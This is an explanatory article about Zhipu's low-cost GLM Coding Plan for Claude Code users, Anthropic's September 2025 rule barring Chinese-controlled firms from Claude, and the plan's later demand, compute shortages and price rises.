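# Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan and Anthropic's 2025 cutoff of Chinese-controlled firms

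## Zhipu's low-cost subscription for Claude Code users, up to September 2025

The GLM Coding Plan is a subscription that gives programmers a usage quota for GLM, a family of language models from the Beijing company Zhipu. Zhipu launched it in September 2025 for users of Claude Code, the programming tool of its American competitor Anthropic. Subscribers keep using Claude Code, but with GLM in place of Anthropic's model, Claude. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they operate. The same day, Zhipu offered Claude users a way to move to GLM.

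### The two companies and their products

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. It calls itself Z.ai abroad and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. For most of its history it relied on custom work, installing models for companies and government bodies. Its draft prospectus reported more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025 and revenue of 312.4 million yuan (around $43 million) for 2024. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked it second by revenue among Chinese sellers of general-purpose language models, with a 6.6% share. By the first half of 2026, most of its revenue came from customers who send requests to models on its platform. Zhipu reported that they accounted for 825 million of its 954 million yuan in revenue for that period.

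Anthropic, founded in San Francisco in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. Customers either subscribe (Claude Pro costs $20 a month, the largest Claude Max plan $200) or pay by usage. Claude Code, released in 2025, lets the model read and edit a project's files and run the result. It works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To change a file or run a test, it needs a harness such as Claude Code, software that gives the model tools and carries out the actions specified in its output. The model usually runs on another company's server, and the harness reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Providers measure usage in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. If a model is open-weight, anyone can also download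 its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. GLM-4.5, the model behind the Coding Plan at launch, is open-weight, but Claude is not.

### OpenAI's block of 2024

Zhipu had previously courted customers cut off by an American developer. In June 2024 OpenAI sent memos to developers in China warning that it would soon end their API access. OpenAI had never officially served the country, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that it was enforcing an existing policy. The block began on 9 July and applied to places missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries. These included mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*.

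Chinese competitors Alibaba and Zhipu immediately posted notices urging developers to switch, and companies were soon competing with offers of free tokens. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Alibaba offered 22 million for its Qwen-plus model, Baidu offered 50 million, and Zhipu offered 50 million for GLM-4, its main model at the time, plus 100 million for the cheaper GLM-4 Air. In a statement to the South China Morning Post, Zhipu called its offer a "special migration plan". It included training and consulting and, according to Digitimes, as many tokens as a developer had been using with OpenAI. Much of this offer, including its name, returned in September 2025.

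OpenAI's block was incomplete. Caixin Global (2024) reported that Chinese developers who worked through overseas servers noticed no immediate change, and Microsoft continued to supply OpenAI's models to customers in Hong Kong through its cloud. OpenAI's block was based on where a request came from. Using a server abroad does not get around Anthropic's later rule, which is based on who owns the customer.

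### Zhipu's turn to coding

Competition within China pushed Zhipu towards programmers. Around the Lunar New Year of 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Zhipu's corporate customers started asking for DeepSeek instead. KrASIA, drawing on reporting by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, quotes a Zhipu employee who took five or six customer calls a day over the holiday, most of them about whether Zhipu could install DeepSeek's model. Another employee estimated that nearly 30% of customers switched, and said Zhipu kept some of the others by offering steep discounts.

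That estimate comes from one person and counts customers rather than revenue. Zhipu's prospectus shows revenue of 190.9 million yuan in the first half of 2025, up from 44.9 million a year earlier. The company was still growing fast, though from contracts it had to defend partly by cutting prices.

In May 2025 Zhipu called an emergency strategy meeting of its core executives and a few shareholders. Until then it had built separate models for conversation, images, video and code, which suited customers who each wanted one thing installed. At the meeting, Zhipu decided to build a single large model instead, with training data that mixed reasoning, coding and "agentic" tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Quite a few shareholders objected to the cost, and they had reason to. Zhipu spent about four times its revenue on research in 2025 and made a net loss of 4.7 billion yuan.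 A single large model was also more expensive to install for a customer who needed only part of it.

KrASIA's dates do not quite fit together. One of its sources says the new model, GLM-4.5, slipped from April to July because the company changed direction at the last minute, but a meeting in May cannot have delayed an April launch. The change probably began earlier, and the meeting either confirmed or debated it.

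Zhipu did not set out to become a coding company either. An employee told 36Kr that reasoning, coding and tool use had no clear order of priority when training began. Other Chinese developers had considered coding and decided against it. Yan Junjie, the founder of rival developer MiniMax, recalled that when he asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether he would go into AI coding, Liang said no. The common view was that only one or two million people in China could write code. Zhipu's customers seem to have led it to focus on coding. After GLM-4.5 came out, large customers kept asking to connect it to their programmers' tools, and coding turned out to be its most popular use.

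### GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025). The model has 355 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to run than if it used them all. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post, *GLM-4.5*, that the parameters carried the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

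The technical report *GLM-4.5* (Chen, Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training. Zhipu first trained specialist models for reasoning, tool use and general chat, then trained the final model on their outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. Zhipu was distilling its own models here, but the term is an accusation when the outputs come from the model of a competitor that has forbidden the practice.

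The same report compares GLM-4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, the mid-priced Claude model of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that the model must fix in existing code, GLM-4.5 solved 64.2% and Sonnet 4 solved 70.4%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests complex work at the command line, GLM-4.5 was slightly ahead, 37.5% to 35.5%. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's more expensive model, scored higher than GLM-4.5 on both.

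Zhipu also ran a test inside Claude Code, which is more telling for the later subscription. It wrote 52 programming tasks and had human experts work through each one with the different models, adjusting their instructions as they went, until the task was done or had failed. The judges looked first at whether the model completed the task, and used efficiency and reliability to break ties. Against Sonnet 4, GLM-4.5 won 21 tasks (40.4%), tied 5 (9.6%) and lost 26 (50%).

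All of these numbers come from Zhipu, which chose the tasks and supplied the judges in its own test, and Willison had seen no independent benchmarks when the model appeared. Some outside evidence followed in September, when GLM-4.5 ranked fifth in the world on both Chatbot Arena and WebDev Arena, public leaderboards for general and coding ability, according to the prospectus. GLM-4.5 seems to have been a little weaker than Sonnet 4 at repairing large programs and close to it elsewhere, which is about what Zhipu's figures show.

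### How GLM runs inside Claude Code

A setting called the base URL determines which server Claude Code sends its model requests to. The default is Anthropic's. A subscriber to Zhipu's plan installs Claude Code as usual, changes the base URL to an address on Zhipu's platform, and replaces the Anthropic access key with one from Zhipu.

Claude Code requests Claude models by name, so those names must also be mapped to GLM models. It uses a main model for planning and writing code and a smaller, faster one for simpler tasks such as searching files. At launch, Zhipu assigned GLM-4.5 to the main role and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, to the simpler tasks. Zhipu later moved this mapping to its own server, so Claude Code displays the name of a Claude model even though a GLM model is running.

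Once the settings are in place, a task runs like this:

1. The user types an instruction. Claude Code packs it together with its own standing instructions, a description of its tools and the contents of any files it has read, all in the format that Anthropic designed for Claude.
2. Claude Code sends the package to the base URL, which is now Zhipu's server. The key tells Zhipu whose quota to charge.
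3. Zhipu's server converts the request into the form that GLM expects and runs the model. The conversion matters most for tools, since Zhipu trained GLM to write its tool requests in a layout of its own.
4. The answer travels back in Anthropic's format. If GLM has asked to edit a file or run a command, Claude Code does so on the user's computer, with the user's permission, and sends the outcome to Zhipu in the next request. This repeats until the task is finished.

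Developers who have written their own software for Claude can switch in much the same way. According to Zhipu's guide, they need to change only the key, the base URL and the model name.

Subscribers keep Claude Code's commands, tools and permission prompts, but they use Zhipu's model and pay Zhipu. Users in a hurry to save money may overlook that Claude Code now sends whatever it reads, including a firm's private source code, to Zhipu's servers instead of Anthropic's. A firm that trusts neither company could run GLM-4.5 on its own machines, since the model is open-weight, but a model of that size needs expensive hardware.

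"Compatible" means only that the two programs can exchange messages, and doesn't guarantee good answers. Zhipu acknowledges in its guide that its interface still differs from Claude's in some situations. Some features of Claude Code also depend on Anthropic's own servers or accounts. In the documentation for later versions, Anthropic explains that tool search, which helps the model find the right tool, is off by default when the base URL points to another company's server, and that the web version of Claude Code requires a Claude subscription. Anthropic can also change the message format at any time, and Zhipu has to keep up.

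### Prices and the "one-seventh" claim

The plan launched with two tiers. Baumann gives their quotas and dollar prices in *zAI and Cline deliver frontier-level AI coding for just $3*, a post for Cline, another coding tool that works with the plan. A prompt is one user instruction, which may trigger many requests to the model.

| Plan | Quota | First month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM Coding Lite | 120 prompts per 5 hours | $3 | $6 |
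| GLM Coding Pro | 600 prompts per 5 hours | $15 | $30 |

In China the Lite tier cost 20 yuan a month. The developer tomshine, who blogged about setting up GLM-4.5 in Claude Code, mentions a limited-time offer of three months for 60 yuan, and AI News Today's *GLM-4.6* (2025) gives a price of 20 yuan, or $2.80, at the end of September. Zhipu also added a third tier, Max, with four times the quota of Pro at twice the price.

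Zhipu advertised the plan at one-seventh of Claude's price. The calculation appears in gfish's *Claude Alternative Alert*, a promotional blog post published in January 2026, after a newer GLM model had taken over. The post compares Lite, at 20 yuan, with Anthropic's Claude Pro subscription, which at $20 (about 145 yuan) costs 7.25 times as much.

The arithmetic is right, but it uses the introductory price. gfish advertises 50% off the first purchase, and the dollar prices follow the same pattern, with Lite doubling from $3 to $6 after a month. At $6, the plan costs 30% of the price of Claude Pro. gfish also quotes 240 yuan for a full year, so a buyer who paid for the year upfront would keep the rate of 20 yuan a month. KrASIA applies the same fraction to the price of the GLM-4.5 model compared with Claude Sonnet 4, and doesn't mention the subscription.

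Zhipu also promised three times the usage of Claude Pro. If that held, each unit of use cost about a twenty-second of Anthropic's price during the discount and a tenth afterwards. These ratios somewhat overstate GLM's advantage, because a prompt to a weaker model produces less finished work on average. The plan was still very cheap, and heavy users probably valued the larger quota as much as the lower price. Anthropic had announced in late July that it would put weekly limits on Claude Pro and Max from late August. In a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It also said that one customer on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars in model time. The limits gave people who ran Claude Code around the clock a reason to look for a second supplier.

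### When the plan launched

KrASIA dates the launch to September 2025 but gives no day. The plan existed in some form by Friday 5 September. Tiger Brokers' *Zhipu Launches Special Migration Plan for Claude Users*, which summarizes the offer Zhipu made that day, lists monthly GLM-4.5 coding packages at one-seventh of Claude's price, with three times the usage. TelecomLive's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025) shows that the offer followed the news about Anthropic. If both dates are right, the subscription went on sale between 1 and 5 September. It is unclear whether anyone could buy it before Anthropic's announcement.

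Zhipu had tested GLM-4.5 inside Claude Code by the end of July, and the file name of the setup script it gave Claude Code users contains a timestamp for 28 July, the day the model came out. Zhipu had therefore connected its model to Anthropic's tool more than five weeks before Anthropic changed its terms. It was already trying to win over Claude Code users in general, and it would very likely have sold them the same subscription that autumn even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

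## Anthropic's ownership rule and Zhipu's migration offer, September 2025

Before September 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude by location. Its terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's Vertex cloud service allowed use only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports" (Anthropic, 2024). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed Singapore and Taiwan as supported, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. RTÉ noted that firms based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services before the new rule.

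A Chinese company could get round a restriction based only on location by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and buying Claude through it as a local customer. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted regions were still using Claude in this and other ways. It therefore made access depend on a customer's ownership as well as its location.

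Anthropic dated the announcement 4 September, while many accounts give the 5th, probably because of time zones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) is timestamped 05:06 UTC on 5 September, which was late evening on the 4th in San Francisco and early afternoon on the 5th in Beijing.

### What the rule covers

Anthropic's ownership rule bars companies and organizations from using Claude if their ownership structures "subject them to control" from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it, regardless of where they operate. This "includes" entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

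A firm more than 50% owned from an unsupported region is excluded regardless of who runs it. Because the rule uses the word "includes", a firm below that threshold may also be excluded if someone in an unsupported region controls it by other means.

The rule took effect immediately and applied to customers who used Claude through a cloud provider as well as those who bought it directly, according to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could be affected. All three are based in China, so the change mattered to them mainly through their foreign subsidiaries.

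Press coverage focused on China, but Anthropic wrote the rule for "unsupported regions" in general. Ethiopia and Venezuela are also missing from the April 2026 list of supported regions. Read literally, the rule would bar a London firm with an Ethiopian parent company, although Anthropic doesn't seem to have had such a firm in mind in its reasoning about authoritarian adversaries.

### Three ownership structures

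Anthropic had in mind cases such as a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Beijing company. A rule based only on location would allow the subsidiary to use Anthropic's services, because Singapore is a supported country. The ownership rule bars it because its parent is headquartered in Beijing, even if its staff are all Singaporean or its product has nothing to do with AI.

A US start-up with a 30% Chinese investor can probably keep using Claude if American founders and funds hold the other 70%, because it is well under the ownership threshold. It could still lose access under the general test if the investor controls it in another way. For example, if the investor's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the investor has 300 of the 370 votes for every 100 shares, or 81%. A right to appoint most of the board could have the same effect.

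Anthropic's rule is also unclear when a firm has two Chinese investors. If one Chinese company holds 30% and an unrelated one holds 25%, companies headquartered in China together own 55%. Anthropic uses the plural "companies", which suggests adding the stakes together, but it doesn't say so outright. Unrelated investors may also have no joint control over the firm.

Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German software firm. There are two common ways to measure the Beijing company's indirect stake. One is to multiply the holdings, which gives it a 36% economic interest in the German firm (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The other is to follow control down the chain. The Beijing company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the German firm's other owners, so the Beijing company controls the German firm. Anthropic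 doesn't specify which method "indirectly" refers to, but it hardly matters here because the general test of control would bar the German firm anyway.

The choice of method can matter when a company has both direct and indirect holdings. For example, the Beijing company might own 30% of the German firm directly and 40% of a holding company that owns another 60%, with local owners holding the last 10%. Multiplying and adding gives 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is over the threshold. Under the control method, only the direct 30% counts, because the Beijing company has no majority at the holding company and so can't rely on its votes. The German firm may then keep Claude.

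It is also unclear whether the rule covers a 50-50 joint venture with a Chinese partner, since half is not "more than 50%" and neither partner controls the company alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* describes the rule as covering joint ventures, but that is safe to assume only where the Chinese partner has the majority or the deciding vote.

### The rule in Anthropic's current terms

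In 2025 Anthropic's threshold mentioned only companies as owners. A founder living in Beijing who personally owned all of a Singapore firm fell outside those words, though probably not outside the general test. The current policy covers such owners explicitly. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) lists three excluded groups:

- people physically in an unsupported region
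- companies registered there and their employees, even employees working in a supported country
- companies in which people or organizations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

It is still unclear who counts as a person "from" an unsupported region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the owners as people or organizations "there", which suggests the test is residence, not nationality. On that reading, a Chinese citizen who lives in California and owns a start-up there could use Claude.

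The broader wording is older than some coverage implied. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced in October that a revised policy would take effect on 12 November, and the Russian business daily Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported a tightening. But Meduza compared the November regional policy with the 12 May version and found no difference. Anthropic must have adopted the broader wording by May 2026, and may have used it in the policy from the start and shortened it for the original announcement.

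The rule is a contractual condition, not a law. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* online in November 2026 has no ownership test of its own but incorporates the regional policy. Under these terms, customers must cooperate when Anthropic asks them to verify their identity, and Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be in breach.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they struggle to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Anthropic named no statute, but the usual example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. The worry is mostly about what a subsidiary could build or learn with Claude and then have to hand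 over, since Claude's parameters stay on servers that the customer can't reach.

Anthropic also said that a subsidiary could use Claude to develop products that end up with an adversary's military or intelligence services, but it gave no example of this happening. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cited Wall Street Journal reporting that a wide range of companies were helping China's army adopt advanced technology, from underwater drones to combat decision-making. That reporting is evidence that commercial firms supply the army, but not that any of them used Claude to do so.

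The distillation of Claude by Chinese developers was a separate concern. Anthropic's March 2024 terms already prohibited all customers from training competing models. The ownership rule let Anthropic refuse likely offenders at the start instead of having to detect distillation in their traffic. The announcement contains no evidence that a subsidiary had distilled Claude, and Anthropic made its detailed accusations later.

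Anthropic also openly cited commercial competition, saying it did not want the barred firms to use Claude to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so this reason is partly self-interest. Still, a firm concerned only with its profits would more likely have barred rival AI developers and kept the Chinese-owned banks and game studios as customers. The broad rule fits better with the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic also argued for strong export controls in the same announcement.

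### The expected cost and the claim of a "first"

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had said that week that its annualized revenue passed $5 billion in August 2025. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the loss would be around 4% to 6% of annualized revenue. Anthropic was growing fast enough to afford this, but it still gave up substantial revenue. The estimate suggests that Chinese-controlled firms had been spending heavily on Claude.

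OpenAI had blocked API access from China more than a year before Anthropic's rule, so Semafor was wrong to call the rule the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specializes in the AI industry, made a narrower claim in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, calling it the first time a major US AI company had imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". The rule was new because it stopped Chinese-owned firms from qualifying by operating outside China. In July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier AI company with such a restriction.

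### Zhipu's offer

Zhipu answered within hours. In a post on its WeChat account on Friday 5 September, it offered to help Claude users move to GLM-4.5, and told API customers that they could do so by replacing the API address, as TelecomLive reported. The offer had several parts:

- 20 million free tokens for new users
- the discounted coding package, at a claimed one-seventh of Claude's price and with three times the usage
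- a claimed output speed of 55 tokens a second
- help with the move for corporate customers

The 20 million free tokens were enough for a trial but not for much sustained programming. A request could plausibly use 50,000 tokens once Claude Code has added a project's files, and at that rate the free tokens would last for 400 requests. Zhipu had offered OpenAI's customers far more in 2024.

At 55 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes about 18 seconds to write, which would be comfortable for interactive work. But the speed and the threefold usage are both Zhipu's own claims, and a single speed figure is little guide to performance at busy hours. It also excludes the wait before the first word appears, which grows with the amount of text the model has to read.

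For companies, the migration help may have been worth more than the tokens. Changing a base URL takes a minute, but a company that has built a product on Claude also has to rewrite its prompts for a different model, test the results again and perhaps explain to its customers where their data now goes.

### Who needed a new supplier

The announcement affected fewer people than the phrase "Claude users" suggests, because only Chinese-controlled firms operating in supported countries, such as the Singapore subsidiary above, newly lost access. These firms had been paying customers, and Zhipu's corporate help suited them best.

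Anthropic's terms already excluded individuals in China, so the ownership rule took no rights away from them. RTÉ reported that some still reached American chatbots. Zhipu's offer let people in China get a similar service openly, pay in yuan and stop worrying about losing their accounts.

Zhipu could also sell to programmers elsewhere who did not work for Chinese-owned companies. They could keep using Claude, so Zhipu had to persuade them on price. A Chinese citizen working for a French company in Paris was in this group too, because the 2025 announcement concerned the ownership of organizations and did not mention nationality.

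### Arguments over the rule

The most immediate objection was that the rule sends paying customers to Chinese competitors, and within a day Zhipu had made them a migration offer. The executive who spoke to the Financial Times accepted that some business would go to competitors, according to The Decoder. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the decision as a matter of responsibility and wrote that keeping AI from misuse by authoritarian states "requires collective commitment".

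If Anthropic lost $200 million of business a year and all of it went to Zhipu for the same amount of use, Zhipu would collect about $29 million at one-seventh of the price, or two-thirds of its 2024 revenue. This rough figure is an upper limit, because Zhipu would have had to share the business with Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, and some of it probably went to American companies. OpenAI's block depended on location, so a Singapore subsidiary that lost Claude could turn to OpenAI instead. That option also weakens Anthropic's reply, because a collective commitment has little effect if only one company makes it.

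Another objection was that firms could easily avoid the rule, since a subsidiary can buy through a reseller and an employee can open a personal account. The older limits also seem to have been easy to evade. Zhipu used Claude Sonnet 4 for its July 2025 comparison, when Anthropic already excluded companies based in Beijing, so it presumably had indirect access. Anthropic argued that the rule closed the most convenient workaround, the foreign subsidiary with an ordinary corporate account. That aim is modest but reasonable, because a large company with lawyers and auditors may hesitate to breach a contract openly even when it is unlikely to be caught.

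By July 2026, the Financial Times had found that some Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, were still using Claude, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic replied that it was continually improving its detection.

The main objection in principle is that the rule judges firms by their owners rather than their conduct. A Chinese-owned hotel group in Singapore that uses Claude to answer guests' emails loses access, just as a military contractor does. Anthropic's answer is that if a state can force a company to cooperate, the company's record and its managers' good intentions offer little protection, and Anthropic couldn't see how Claude's work was used afterward. The contract already had rules about conduct, but they help only when Anthropic can observe that conduct.

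That answer is persuasive for firms whose work would interest an army, an intelligence service or an AI developer. It is much weaker for the hotel group, which has little that any of them would want. Anthropic could have exempted low-risk businesses, but it would then have had to investigate each applicant and trust what it was told. A 50% threshold is easier to apply, but it also cuts off harmless firms.

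## Demand, shortages and higher prices, October 2025 to November 2026

By early December 2025, Zhipu's sales to developers were running at more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China’s First AI IPO* (2025). CGTN (2026), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, attributed that revenue to the coding subscription, which it said had 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries. The plan had more than 242,000 paying developers by the end of March 2026, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's listed name.

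CGTN's two figures work out at about 56 yuan a month per developer, nearly three times the discounted price of Lite, the cheapest tier. Many subscribers must have paid the full price or bought a bigger quota.

After March, Zhipu reported the plan's usage instead of subscriber numbers. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, it said calls to GLM through the plan had grown more than 23-fold between the start of the year and late August. Zhipu was rationing new subscriptions for most of that time, so much of the increase probably came from existing customers running longer tasks.

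### Where the subscribers were

Zhipu's 2025 accounts don't break down revenue by country. The company says only that its revenue came "substantially" from customers in China. In January 2026 it told CNBC that most users were in the United States and China, according to Particle.news' *Chinese Coding Model GLM 4.7 Gains U.S. Traction as Zhipu Curbs Access*. These statements can both be true, because nearly three-quarters of 2025 revenue came from models that Zhipu installed on customers' own machines, and even a large number of Americans on a cheap subscription would bring in little revenue compared with those contracts.

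The hours of congestion also indicate that the heaviest load came from Asia, perhaps with some from Europe. Zhipu's servers were slowest on weekday afternoons, Beijing time, and the company later charged extra for use between 14:00 and 18:00. Those hours fall in the middle of the night in New York and in the morning in Europe.

### From GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.4

Zhipu replaced the model behind the plan every couple of months. GLM-4.6, released at the end of September 2025, scores 32 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. GLM-5.3, released eleven months later, scores 60.

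GLM-4.7 followed in December, and gfish and others advertised its coding ability. It ranked sixth on LMArena's WebDev leaderboard (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On Code Arena, where people vote between two models' work, gfish gives GLM-4.7 a rating of 1449 and Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 1480. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 31-point gap means voters would prefer GLM-4.7 about 46% of the time.

Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026 and said that it closely matched Opus 4.5 in real programming, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026). Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. The price-comparison page *GLM Coding Plan* claims that GLM-5.1 reaches about 94% of Opus 4.6's performance on coding benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because the page promotes the subscription.

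GLM-5.2 came out in June. The Miami Herald reported that CNBC had found it within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on an agentic benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. GLM-5.3 followed in August and beat Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* called the scores genuine but said the model was probably narrower than Fable, with its training concentrated on the most valuable uses. Zhipu also released GLM-5.3-Flash, at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price.

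On 23 November Zhipu opened GLM-5.4 to all subscribers (第一财经, *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*, 2026). The model passes text through the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding many parameters. The announcement did not include scores comparing the model with Claude.

### Why Zhipu ran short of computing power

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to the model. Zhipu estimated in BigModel's *老用户权益说明* (2026), a notice to existing subscribers, that one prompt in a coding tool triggers 15 to 30 calls. Claude Code resends the files and the history of the task with each call. At 50,000 tokens a call, the model would process 0.75 to 1.5 million input tokens for one prompt. Servers can store and reuse some of the repeated work, but the stored material takes up memory on the chips for as long as the task runs.

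Better models made the shortages worse. Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5* that GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.7, so each copy needs about twice the memory. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of input at once, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Subscribers could therefore give it much larger projects for the same monthly fee.

The first serious shortage followed the release of GLM-4.7. Users had been getting slow responses and errors when too many requests arrived at once. Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) reported that on 21 January 2026 Zhipu announced it would cut new subscriptions to 20% of their previous daily level from 23 January. It released each day's allocation at 10 a.m. and let existing subscribers renew as usual. Zhipu also promised to act against "malicious" use, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force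 Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*.

Three weeks later Zhipu launched GLM-5 without enough capacity to serve it. Subscribers to Max, the most expensive tier, got full access. Pro users could hit limits at busy times, and Zhipu planned to admit Lite users gradually, in off-peak hours, after the Chinese New Year. It then apologised for unclear rules, a slow rollout and a badly designed upgrade process for existing users. Zhong reported in *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan* that affected Lite and Pro users could cancel and request a refund. Zhipu's shares fell almost 23% in a day.

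Zhipu blamed part of the continuing shortage on OpenClaw, a popular agent program that can keep a model working for hours. In March it launched a separate subscription for such agents, the Claw Plan, which passed 400,000 subscribers in 20 days. This added to demand while Zhipu was still rationing the Coding Plan.

Zhipu also discouraged use at busy times. By July, a call to GLM-5.2 during a four-hour period on weekday afternoons used three times as much of a subscriber's quota as a call at other times. The Lite plan then allowed about 400 prompts a week, or about 133 for a subscriber who worked only in those hours.

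The daily limit was still in force on 28 July, according to *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (天天时讯广角, 2026). Zhipu reopened the plan to everyone on 31 July, a little over six months after it began rationing. *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (吕, 2026) attributed the reopening to added capacity and reported that Zhipu had built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips.

### Chinese chips and US export restrictions

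The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to companies on the list, and Washington normally refuses to grant one. Zhipu could still rent computing power from other companies in China, but by 2026 it was turning to Chinese chips. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in March that the company was speeding up the switch to meet demand, according to Mo and Chen of Reuters. The Information's *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* reported that Zhipu was considering a chip of its own.

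By August Zhipu was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It said that their cost per token for coding, relative to performance, was about the same as that of mainstream imported chips. The chips' main weakness is limited memory capacity and speed, both of which matter in long coding sessions, and Zhipu found inputs of a million tokens especially hard to support. Its engineers rewrote the serving software to do more calculation so that it could move less data, and reported that performance on the same hardware tripled.

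The export restrictions probably prolonged the shortage and took up engineers' time. They can't explain all of the shortage, because Anthropic, which can buy American chips freely, also put weekly limits on its subscribers in 2025, and Zhipu's sales grew faster than almost any company could have added servers.

### What subscribers paid

On 12 February 2026, the day after GLM-5 came out, Zhipu raised the plan's prices by at least 30% for new subscribers, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. It also ended the first-purchase discount. If Zhipu applied the minimum rise to Lite's full monthly price of $6, the first month went from $3 to $7.80 for a new customer.

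By late April, Lite cost $18 a month outside China (PG, 2026, *Is The GLM Coding Plan Lite Still Available for $9 Per Quarter?*). The biggest rise in China came at the end of July. The table converts the 2026 yuan prices at about 6.7 to the dollar and compares Lite with Claude Pro at $20, assuming Anthropic kept that price throughout.

| Date | Lite, per month | Pro | Max | Lite as share of Claude Pro |
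|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, first month | $3 | $15 | not yet on sale | 15% |
| September 2025, later months | $6 | $30 | $60 (added later) | 30% |
| 12 February 2026 | at least $7.80 | up at least 30% | up at least 30% | at least 39% |
| Late April 2026, outside China | $18 | – | – | 90% |
| China, until 30 July 2026 | 49 yuan ($7) | 149 yuan ($22) | 469 yuan ($70) | 36% |
| China, from 30 July 2026 | 118 yuan ($18) | 538 yuan ($80) | 1,078 yuan ($160) | 88% |

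The July prices for Pro and Max appear in a machine-written article, 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026). Ma's *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (2026) confirms the Pro price, which had risen to 3.6 times its old level. By then Zhipu was also selling the plan on Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping site.

Zhipu had been cutting quotas too. At launch, the Lite plan allowed 120 prompts every five hours with no weekly limit, so a subscriber who used the full quota in eight of those periods could send 960 prompts in a week. The version on sale before the July change allowed about 80 every five hours and 400 a week. Even with these lower limits, Zhipu estimated that a subscriber who used the whole allowance received model use worth 15 to 30 times the monthly fee at API prices.

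The plan introduced in July measures use in tokens instead of prompts and deducts it from a monthly credit allowance. Lite includes 10,000 credits, Pro 60,000 and Max 140,000. Max's allowance is 14 times Lite's, down from 20 times under the old quotas. Off-peak use consumes half as many credits, and 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026) reported that weekends count as off-peak all day. Existing subscribers could keep their old terms, and many could renew at the old price.

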